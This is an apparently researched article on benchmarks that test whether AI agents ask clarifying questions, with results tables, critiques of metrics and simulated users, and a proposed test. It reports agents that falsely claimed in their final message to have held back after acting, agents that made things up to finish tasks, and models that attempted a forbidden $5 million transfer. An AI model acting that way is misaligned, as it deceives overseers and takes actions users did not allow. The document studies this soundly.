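
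The agent asks its questions through a tool that uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the list of hidden gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can get only one answer, and a question that is too broad gets none.

### Why fifty questions score 14.5%

HiL-Bench measures the quality of an agent's questions with two fractions. *Recall* is the share of the hidden gaps that the agent asked about. *Precision* is the share of its questions that targeted a gap. The main measure, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

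Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of a task with five gaps and an agent that asks 50 questions. Four of the questions hit a gap, so recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. The score is

2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.145

or 14.5%. An ordinary average would give this agent 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't make up for poor precision by asking about everything. If it had found the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

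Unlike the value of information, Ask-F1 doesn't weigh a question against the harm it prevents. An agent that asks one perfect question and leaves the other four gaps open scores 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asks 50 questions, though both would fail the task. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report pass@3 (success in at least one of three attempts), but needless questions don't lower that score.

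### The results of April 2026

With all the answers supplied at the start, the first four models solved 75–89% of the tasks. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4–24%. (The results by type of task average out to 77–87% with all the answers, so the wider range probably comes from an earlier round of testing.)

| Tasks and model | Solved with all answers | Solved when it could ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
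|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
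| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The drop looks large partly because an agent needs every answer to solve a task, so one that finds three of four gaps gets no credit on pass@3. Ask-F1 and pass@3 can also rank models differently. On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks.

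Agents did worse on software tasks than on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on their extensive knowledge of ordinary programming practice, whereas a term like "quick pit stop" is more obviously something only the user can define. That would fit the earlier finding that models are good at guessing conventions. But GPT-5.5, in the paper's longer list of results, solved 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks, so the difference doesn't hold for every model.

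### How the model families went wrong

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what had gone wrong. On the database tasks, each family had its own pattern of failures.

The GPT models rarely asked questions and worked confidently from mistaken beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to stand for "stable economic conditions", even though it had notes stating that the column did not exist in the database. In another run, it was asked for mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. Having someone to ask barely changed these models' failures, because they seldom saw a reason to ask.

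Claude Opus 4.6 explored far more than other models, using up to five times as many tokens, but often never ran the query it needed. It was also the only model to write that a task was impossible. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short account of the same work, highlights that Claude recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures". In these failures, an agent pursues the wrong objective or makes something up to finish. The 45% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it describes nine runs out of 20 and Claude had nobody to ask in those runs. When Claude could ask someone, the figure was eight out of 20, which is better evidence that it can recognize a problem and still not resolve it.

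Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions about databases, but only about one in three were about missing information. The rest were often too broad. The model tended to stall before running a query when it couldn't ask questions, but usually ran one when it could, though often with the wrong details.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that GPT needs to learn to detect uncertainty, Claude to act on it, and Gemini to ask precise questions. This fits the database results. On the software tasks, though, the three model families failed in much more similar ways, and Claude's questions were the least precise, so the results don't show that these weaknesses are fixed traits of each company's models.

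### How far the scores had moved by December

Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the public leaderboard, had far higher scores at the top on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 79.67 | ± 4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 | ± 4.38 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 | ± 4.48 |
| Muse Ember | 74.00 | ± 4.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 | ± 5.19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00 | ± 5.31 |
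| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 | ± 5.42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.33 | ± 5.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 | ± 5.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 | ± 3.87 |

The leaderboard's score column has no label, but it is almost certainly pass@3 over all 300 tasks. Most of the scores correspond to a whole number of tasks; for example, 79.67% is 239 out of 300. The older models' scores are also close to their pass@3 in the paper and far from their Ask-F1. GPT-5.4 scores 9.67 on the leaderboard, compared with a pass@3 of 9% and an Ask-F1 of 34% in the paper. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 4.33, compared with 4% and 28%.

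The text on the same page still gives the April results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 led with 24%, but the table now lists that model at 38.33%. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are also 11 to 15 points higher than in the paper, and Scale Labs doesn't explain why. It is safer to compare scores within the table, because the rise from the paper's 24% to today's 79.67% includes some unexplained change in the testing. Within the table, the best Claude model scores twice as high as Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra solves more than six times as many tasks as GPT-5.4.

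Even so, agents have improved a lot, and the claim that no leading agent can fill the gaps in a task by asking is out of date. In April, models could almost never solve these tasks by guessing. Unless newer models are much better at guessing, Muse Wonder must have noticed every gap, asked about it and used the answer in at least one attempt on most of the tasks.

This skill hasn't come automatically with general ability, though. Gemini 4 Carbon discovered the rules of nearly all of ARC Prize's games, but at a medium effort setting it solves only half of these tasks. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember is well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Some newer models did worse than the ones they replaced. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.33, down from 41.67 for Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.33, down from 39.67 for GPT-5.5.

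Users should also expect a success rate below 79.67% in practice, because they normally give an agent one attempt instead of three. If Muse Wonder had the same chance of success on every task, it would succeed 41% of the time per attempt. The real figure is probably higher, since some tasks are easier than others. The table also doesn't show how many needless questions the agent asked, so although under-asking has clearly fallen, over-asking may have risen.

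### The same models in commercial scaffolds

All the models in the table above ran in SWE-agent, a scaffold whose instructions say that a knowledgeable person is available and that the agent should ask about anything it can't resolve. Commercial scaffolds may give less encouragement. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of them with default settings. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 3%. The two models solved 29% and 27% in the original paper, though the tasks may not have been exactly the same. Some of the commercial scaffolds strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to doing the work, which is when most of HiL-Bench's gaps appear.

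More forceful instructions and an extra tool for asking raised Codex from 7% to 53% and increased the number of questions almost tenfold. Claude Code's best result was 15%. Claude tended to drop a question if it thought the existing code implied an answer, and it asked more when the instructions did not allow that as a reason to skip a question.

Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps, so telling an agent to ask more is unlikely to make it do worse on the benchmark. But users whose requests are complete would get unnecessary questions, so a fair test also needs tasks with no gaps.

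### Can agents tell a complete request from an incomplete one?

In *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real bug reports that people had judged complete and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. A simulated user had the full report and could answer questions from it. In separate experiments, they tested whether agents noticed that information was missing, asked for it and used the answer.

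To test whether the agent noticed when a report was vague, they gave it either the full report or the vague one and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. One set of instructions said only that the agent could ask if something was unclear, while another said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Missed a needed question, mild instructions | Asked needlessly, mild instructions | Missed a needed question, strong instructions | Asked needlessly, strong instructions |
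|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, including 93% of the complete reports, so its questions didn't show that it had noticed a gap. DeepSeek asked less when encouraged more, for no obvious reason, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Still, the comparison shows why a rise in the number of questions is poor evidence of better judgement unless the needless ones are counted too.

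The three-turn limit is a little strict for agents that explore before asking. But the vague reports were stripped of code snippets and error messages, and an agent can notice their absence without exploring.

### Are the questions any good?

For the other two steps, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions. They measured how much information an agent gained by comparing numerical representations of the information it had before and after the conversation. Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked when asking was optional, gained the most (0.179) but used about six questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost as much (0.171) from four. It read the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there, whereas Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, and the code already answered some of their questions. DeepSeek also asked about technical details that a person reporting a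 fault wouldn't know. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and gained the least.

Most of these models could evidently ask useful questions once they had to, but their phrasing varies more. Huang and colleagues recorded one agent replying "No concrete goal Please specify" to a request that was missing its goal. Another asked which company's transactions it should look for, where to save the result and what format to use. A user could answer all three questions in one reply, though HiL-Bench would supply at most one of the answers.

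Pu and colleagues had a language model judge agents' questions on LHAW, their benchmark of long jobs with missing details. The most common fault was combining several questions into one. Among runs in which the agent asked questions, the judge found faults in 97% of GPT-5.2's and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Yet GPT-5.2 gained more from asking than Gemini did, so clumsy wording can't be the main obstacle.

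### What agents do with the answers

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, every model fixed significantly more faults than it did from the vague report alone, but significantly fewer than it did from the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 fixed up to 80% as many as they did with the full report. The researchers at one point describe this as recovering 80% of the gap, but that overstates the benefit of asking, because the agents would have fixed some of those faults without it. Sonnet 4 is better at programming than either model, but it fixed only 61% as many faults as it did with the full report.

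Vijayvargiya and colleagues infer that using an answer matters as much as getting one, but one of their comparisons doesn't support this very well. Sonnet 3.5 fixed 39.6% of the faults and Haiku fixed 26.8%, although they learned almost the same amount from their questions. However, relative to how many faults each model fixed when given the full report, the two did similarly well, so Sonnet probably fixed more just because it is better at programming.

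Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same files anyway. It fixed 40.2% of the faults when it had been given the locations and 47.6% when it hadn't. The answers clearly didn't help much, but they didn't necessarily do any harm, because the model may have asked about locations mainly on harder faults.

### How much does asking recover?

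For the LHAW benchmark, Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from each task and ran agents with and without a simulated user. Only the tasks with software tools (MCP-Atlas) have a different original for each altered request, so they give the cleanest measure of how much performance agents lost without the details and regained with the simulated user.

| Model | Complete request | Details removed, no asking | Details removed, could ask | Share of loss recovered | Runs with a question | Points gained per question |
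|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% | 50% | 0.15 |

The percentages in the first three columns are pass@3. Agents succeeded about half as often when details were missing, and asking recovered roughly half of the lost successes.

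The last column shows the gain in pass@3 divided by the total number of questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. An agent can score well on this measure by asking too little, so Pu and colleagues go too far when they conclude in their summary that the strongest agents are those that get the most from each question. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model on any of the three sets of tasks (0.24), but it asked in only 18% of its runs and gained less than five points. An agent should keep asking as long as the benefit of the *next* question outweighs the burden of asking it, even if that lowers the average gain per question.

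On the software repairs, how often each model asked mattered more. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Pu and colleagues found that describing something vaguely in a request can do more damage than leaving it out. If a request says "the file" without saying which one, an agent often picks a file and carries on. The agent is more likely to notice the gap if the request doesn't mention a file at all.

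### When agents hear that questions are costly

In another experiment, Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and ran it 300 times with each version. They measured progress by the share of intermediate steps the agent completed.

| What the note said about the user | Questions | Gain in progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
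| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| (no note) | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent sensibly asked fewer questions when the user was busier, and it cut back more on the ones that didn't matter. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when the detail was harmless and the user was very busy. By contrast, the agents in Ji and colleagues' test barely reacted to hints that a system was live. This may be partly because the notes gave this agent explicit instructions on when to ask, while the hints only described the danger.

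But the agent probably went too far with the busy user. It asked 62 fewer questions than it did with no note, and made 6.6 points less progress. Over 300 runs, that is about 20 tasks' worth of progress, or a third of a task for each question it skipped. If a finished task is worth an hour to the user, each skipped question saved perhaps a minute and lost about 19. The last 80 questions to the waiting user gained only 2.3 points, or about five minutes each by the same estimate. These figures assume that a half-finished task is worth half as much as a finished one, which often isn't true, but the loss with the busy user is large enough that even a very busy person would probably have preferred the questions. A developer who tells an agent that its users are busy should expect it to skip some questions that those users would have wanted.

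### Which step fails most?

In the April HiL-Bench results, most of the performance loss occurred before the agent received any answers. GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task, but the tasks had four gaps on average, so even well-chosen questions could have found at most about a quarter of them.

For the models that asked more, a rough calculation also suggests that the gaps they missed are enough to explain their failures, even if they used every answer perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had the same chance of finding each gap, it would find all four in 0.61⁴, or 14%, of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. It solved 39%. For GPT-5.5 on the software tasks, the same calculation gives 32%, which matches its score. The calculation isn't reliable for every model. It predicts less than 1% for GPT-5.4 on databases,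 where the real figure was 17%, probably because that model found all the gaps in a few easy tasks and hardly any in the rest. If the gaps found by the other models were clustered in the same way, the calculation could also hide some of their failures to use answers.

A missed gap can mean that the agent didn't notice it, noticed it and decided to guess, or asked a question too broad to count. The results from Codex suggest that agents often choose to guess. The same model asked almost ten times as many questions when its instructions required it to ask, so it must have been able to identify many of the gaps it had been passing over. These agents' main weakness was judging which gaps needed a question. Trinh and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and *CONTRA* (2026), an October study of coding agents, also reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary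 questions.

But agents that ask often can still fail. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on LHAW's tool tasks and recovered only 32 of the 58 points it had lost. According to the judge, it asked poorly targeted questions in 47% of the runs in which it asked and misread the reply in 30%. The agents at the top of the December leaderboard may now be closer to this pattern, with most of their remaining failures coming after they decide to ask. Pass@3 alone can't confirm this, and Scale Labs' table has no recall or precision figures for the newer models.

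## How far can tests of asking be trusted?

A test that records only whether an agent finished the task can't show whether the agent asked when it should have. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which gives agents first-person images and has them choose items on websites, includes 28 tasks where the request could mean more than one item. Its evaluators reviewed the 78 runs, across four models, in which the agent chose the right item. In 69 of those runs, at least two items still fit the request when the agent chose. The user's answer had narrowed the options to one item in only three of the 78.

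A sound test has to examine the agent's questions as well as its result. It needs tasks where the agent should ask and closely matched ones where it should go ahead without asking, because otherwise an agent can score well by always asking or never asking. It also has to separate questions that could change the outcome from those that could not, and its simulated users should answer roughly as people do.

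### Matched tasks

In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues give an agent credit only if it carries out one task in a pair and holds back on the other. Five of the eight kinds of reason to hold back are visible at the start, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or contradictory requirements. The other three appear only during the work, for instance when two records disagree.

When a task involves changing something, a program checks the log for the action in question, and a language model judges whether the agent goes ahead or holds back in its final message. The agent passes only if both the log and the message show the right behavior. When the task calls only for a report, the language model alone decides whether the agent passes.

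The 17 models scored between 33.0% and 59.5%. On average, they were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. They got both halves right in about 51% of pairs with a missing detail and 39% of pairs with an ambiguous instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place, but Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks to carry out and 65.4% of the others, while Claude was right on 76.5% and 79.0%.

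The agents held back about as often when the task would change something (63.0%) as when it required only a report (62.0%). This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that hints about a live system barely affected agents. In one case, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

The failures show why the benchmark needs to check both the log and the agent's message. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no forbidden action but never told the user that anything was wrong, so a check of the log alone would have passed those runs. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then wrote that it had held back, so a judge who read only the message would have been satisfied.

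AgentAbstain provides little evidence about the quality of agents' questions, though. A refusal scores the same as a question, even when the agent needs only one missing detail to proceed, and each task ends with the agent's reply, so nobody answers its questions. There is also no human score for comparison. The models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, and with one run per task, the margin of error is about 5.5 points.

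### Which missing facts matter

In many benchmarks, a question counts as useful if it asks about information the researchers removed from the task. Pu and colleagues, for example, flag a question as unnecessary if it asks about information that is still in the task. By that standard, asking about a harmless gap is as good as asking about a critical one.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, replace this judgement with a calculation. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, appeared in November, and they describe it as ongoing work. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses. In each task, the agent gets a short request and incomplete records. It can question an *operator*, a person or simulated user who has facts missing from the records, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00". It can also run a solver, a program that finds the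 best plan under given constraints.

The researchers use a solver too, to work out how much each fact matters. The *loss* ℓ(x; θ) of a plan x in situation θ is 1 if nobody could carry the plan out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. If θ₀ is the situation without a hidden fact h and θ₁ is the situation with it, the *regret* of not knowing h is

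Δ(h) = min over x of max{ℓ(x; θ₀), ℓ(x; θ₁)}

This is the loss still possible under the safest plan. If one plan is best whether or not h holds, the regret is zero and learning whether h holds can't improve the decision.

Facts that look important can have zero regret. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent loses nothing by not asking. Some facts matter only in combination with others. In a task about door-to-door rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride has zero regret if the agent knows only the records, but a regret of 0.141 if it also knows the other hidden facts. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if its regret is above zero in either case.

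They also add decoys, which they call twins. A twin has the same form as a relevant fact but concerns something else and doesn't change the best plan. In the task with the 10:00 deadline for vehicle 1, the twin is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40.

When the agents had every fact from the start, 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% of their first plans when they had to ask.

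| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Relevant facts uncovered | Decoys uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

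The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the decoys. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on those, more than on the smaller tasks. It uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the decoys.

The comparison with decoys is slightly unfair to the agents. An agent that asks when vehicle 2 has to be back can't know that the answer will be 10:40. An answer of 9:00 might have changed the plan, so the question could have been worth asking even though the actual answer didn't matter. Still, an agent can improve its odds of asking a question that matters by drafting a plan first and asking about the limits that the draft comes close to breaking.

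Tang and colleagues score the first plan because a rejection gives the model information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked very few questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two rejections. The other three models' losses started far apart but ended between 0.42 and 0.45, so scoring only the final plan would have hidden most of the differences in how they asked.

The operator also refuses general questions such as "Any other constraints?", because answering one could reveal every fact at once. A real dispatcher might well answer such a question, so the benchmark tests whether agents can choose specific questions, not whether they could get the information in an ordinary conversation. The results come from one run per task, and three of the four models are light "Flash" versions.

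### Do simulated users answer like people?

Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks to see how people answer. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. In these replies, participants often said only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left the fact out of 7% of such replies.

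These participants had the facts in front of them, along with a check of each plan and optional hints. Ordinary users have none of these and may not know which fact the agent is missing, so they could well leave it out more often.

The agent's first plans were infeasible more often with the simulated user than with people (48.5% versus 33%), but its final plans were infeasible slightly less often (6.1% versus 7.6%). A test with only the simulated user would have made the agent seem worse at asking than it was with people, and slightly better at recovering from mistakes.

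The researchers used the sessions to build a second simulated user, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. On 24 tasks, the agent reached the best plan more often with this user than with the ordinary one (20 times instead of 17), but its average final loss rose from 0.136 to 0.167. With either user, more than half of the agent's first plans were infeasible when it had to ask for facts, compared with one or two out of 24 when it received them all at the start. The finding that missing information is the main cause of poor results is therefore more trustworthy than any model's exact score.

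Larger studies of customer service tasks found similar problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do 165 tasks with an agent and compared their behaviour with that of 31 simulated users. On a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. Users who do this also leave the agent little to ask about.

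*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

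Simulated users can also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), 78% of their answers added details absent from the task, and 9% conflicted with it. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. An agent may ask a good question and then fail because the answer it followed was wrong.

HiL-Bench avoids invented answers by giving only stored replies. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but real colleagues don't answer from a fixed set of replies. Huang and colleagues leave out the user. When an agent asks for clarification, they replace the result of that run with the same agent's average result on the task with full instructions. By this estimate, asking would rescue much of the unfinished work but few of the runs that broke an unstated restriction. The method gives poor questions too much credit, because a vague question gets the same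 full instructions as a precise one.

### Gaps that nobody could guess

A more basic problem is that many tests of asking use gaps that no agent could fill alone, which researchers such as Trinh and colleagues choose so that agents can't succeed by luck. An agent that asks about everything unstated can therefore find as many of these gaps as one that first checks whether it could work out the answer. On the photo task, the agent that asks about everything might ask which photos to move even when the destination folder is named "Blurry".

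Tests of rule inference, such as AmbiBench and the ARC-AGI-3 games, have the opposite fault of never letting the model ask. So a model could do well on both types of test without having to choose between inferring a rule and asking about it.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does test that choice. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone belonging to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 events. Across the 130 tasks, the agent can infer some missing details from this history and can learn the others only by asking. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant, but only Jordan knows the time and the party size.

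The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of the tasks. It got 76.3% of the inferable details right and 51.3% of the others, and asked about only 44% of the details that it could learn only by asking. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to look for gaps before starting, it asked about 85% of these details instead of 26%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%.

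Another of their experiments shows why a test needs both kinds of detail. The small model Qwen 3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. But it asked about 34% of the ask-only details with no history and only 21% with the full history. Knowing more about Jordan apparently made the agent less likely to ask about things the history didn't cover. A test would miss this effect if it included no history or gave the agent nobody to ask.

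iPrefBench still leaves out the middle ground. Where the evidence for a preference was mixed, Ning and colleagues edited the history until it was clear, so each detail is either settled or absent. The photo folder, where one example makes a rule 62.5% likely, would not qualify. They also chose ask-only answers that differ from the apps' default settings where possible, which makes guessing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Even so, Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the ask-only details and got 39% of them right. The researchers averaged the two figures differently, but some of its guesses must have succeeded.

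### Does the question tool give the gap away?

A model could also score higher without getting better at judging when to ask, if it has learned that a question tool in a test usually means something is missing. On HiL-Bench, it always does. Gulati and colleagues even warned their agents that information might be missing, which an ordinary user wouldn't do.

Developers could also train models on HiL-Bench itself, since 200 of its 300 tasks are public. The leaderboard scores don't show whether any of them did. Trinh and colleagues trained a model of their own on such tasks and tested it on others from the same collection, all of which had gaps. They report no test on tasks without gaps, so the model may have learned to recognize gaps, to expect them, or both.

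An agent that suspects something is missing won't necessarily ask the right question. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether agents learn a user's standing rules before they need them. When the instructions required agents to ask, only 6% to 10% of most models' questions addressed a rule that mattered later, compared with 10% to 22% for the models that asked without being required to. Suspicion alone isn't enough to pass HiL-Bench either, because agents get no answer to questions that don't address the missing information. But suspicion may make an agent keep asking, and those failed questions don't lower its leaderboard score. The rise in scores since April probably reflects both better judgement and greater willingness to ask, but how much each contributed is unknown.

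There is also evidence that training on incomplete requests doesn't automatically make a model ask too much. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models trained on such requests asked better questions but still stopped too early when they could decide how many to ask.

Trinh and colleagues already have a complete version of every HiL-Bench task. To help settle whether agents treat the question tool as a clue that information is missing, they could run current models on these versions with the tool still available and count the questions, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did with older models. In iPrefBench, the tool is a weaker clue because 54 of the 130 tasks contain nothing the agent needs to ask about. AgentAbstain avoids this problem because its agents ask in their final message, without a special tool.

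### A test that varies the evidence and the stakes

None of these benchmarks varies both how far an example settles the rule and how much a mistake would cost. The photo folder could serve as a small test of this kind. The agent would see one of three sets of examples, and a wrong guess would cost the user 2, 20 or 500 minutes. A question would always take one minute. The table gives the better choice in each case, with the average loss from guessing in brackets:

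| Examples the agent sees | Move, with a report of the rule used (2 minutes) | Move, with no report (20 minutes) | Delete, with no backup (500 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blurry photo from 2019 | Act (0.75) | Ask (7.5) | Ask (187.5) |
| Three blurry photos from 2019 | Act (0.05) | Act (0.5) | Ask (11.7) |
| One sharp photo from 2019 | Act (0) | Act (0) | Act (0) |

For each run, a program would draw the user's rule at random, with "blurry" three times as likely as "from 2019", then pick examples that fit it. It would keep only the runs whose examples match one of the three rows. The agent would need the same starting odds, which it could get from a record of earlier folders, three quarters of them sorted by blur. It would also need to know that the user had searched the folder for each example. The wording of the request and the question tool would be the same in every run, so the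 agent couldn't infer the answer from either.

The evaluators would score the agent's choice by its average loss, regardless of whether a particular guess was right. Over the nine cases, an ideal agent would lose about 4.3 minutes, one that always asked would lose 9, and one that never asked would lose 208. An agent that considered only the stakes, asking whenever a mistake would waste 20 minutes or more, would lose 6.8. One that considered only the evidence, asking whenever it had seen just one ambiguous photo, would lose 15.2. Evaluators would have to publish all nine results, because the deletions dominate the total, so the total alone would hide much needless asking.

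Some users in the test would also have to answer carelessly or leave something out, at rates taken from sessions with real people. In some runs, the user's rule should be one that the earlier folders never suggested, such as "blurry and from 2019". Without those runs, an agent could score perfectly by choosing between two known rules, which is easier than noticing that a third one exists.

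## How can an agent be made to ask well?

The usual ways of training a model give it little reason to ask questions. Telling an agent to ask more usually produces more questions, including some about requests that were already complete. To get it to ask at the right moments, developers can train it to do so or change the scaffold so that looking for gaps is a separate job.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

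Developers often train models by having raters compare two replies to a request, then making the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. A rater who sees only one turn is comparing a finished answer with a question that hasn't yet led to one, so the answer tends to win even if it rests on a guess. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) suspect that this is why models so often settle on one reading of an ambiguous request. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that raters usually reward fluent wording and overlook how much information a question would obtain.

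Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent in simulated customer service. In one version, a language model graded each question for quality. The questions from this version raised the agent's success rate slightly on retail tasks, the kind used in training, from 16.5% to 18.3%. On airline tasks, success fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. That drop is only about three tasks out of 50, but it gives little reason to think that a question graded highly will help the agent.

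The other common method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. Trinh and colleagues point out that a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the agent checked. If the score on the photo task is 1 for moving the right photos and 0 otherwise, guessing "from 2019" scores 1 in 62.5% of attempts, and training on those successes reinforces guessing. Asking would score 1 every time if somebody answered. But tasks in standard coding benchmarks include everything the agent needs, so asking a question there can only waste a turn.

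Even giving a model someone to ask isn't enough to teach it to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, first trained a model on about 1,300 sample conversations containing clarifying questions. After that training, it never asked one. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated user available and rewarded only the final answer. The model asked for clarification on about 8.7% of ambiguous questions. It probably asked too rarely during training to learn that asking helps. Training compared five attempts at each question, and if the model guessed in all five, the comparison couldn't show what a clarifying question would have achieved.

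### Three earlier remedies

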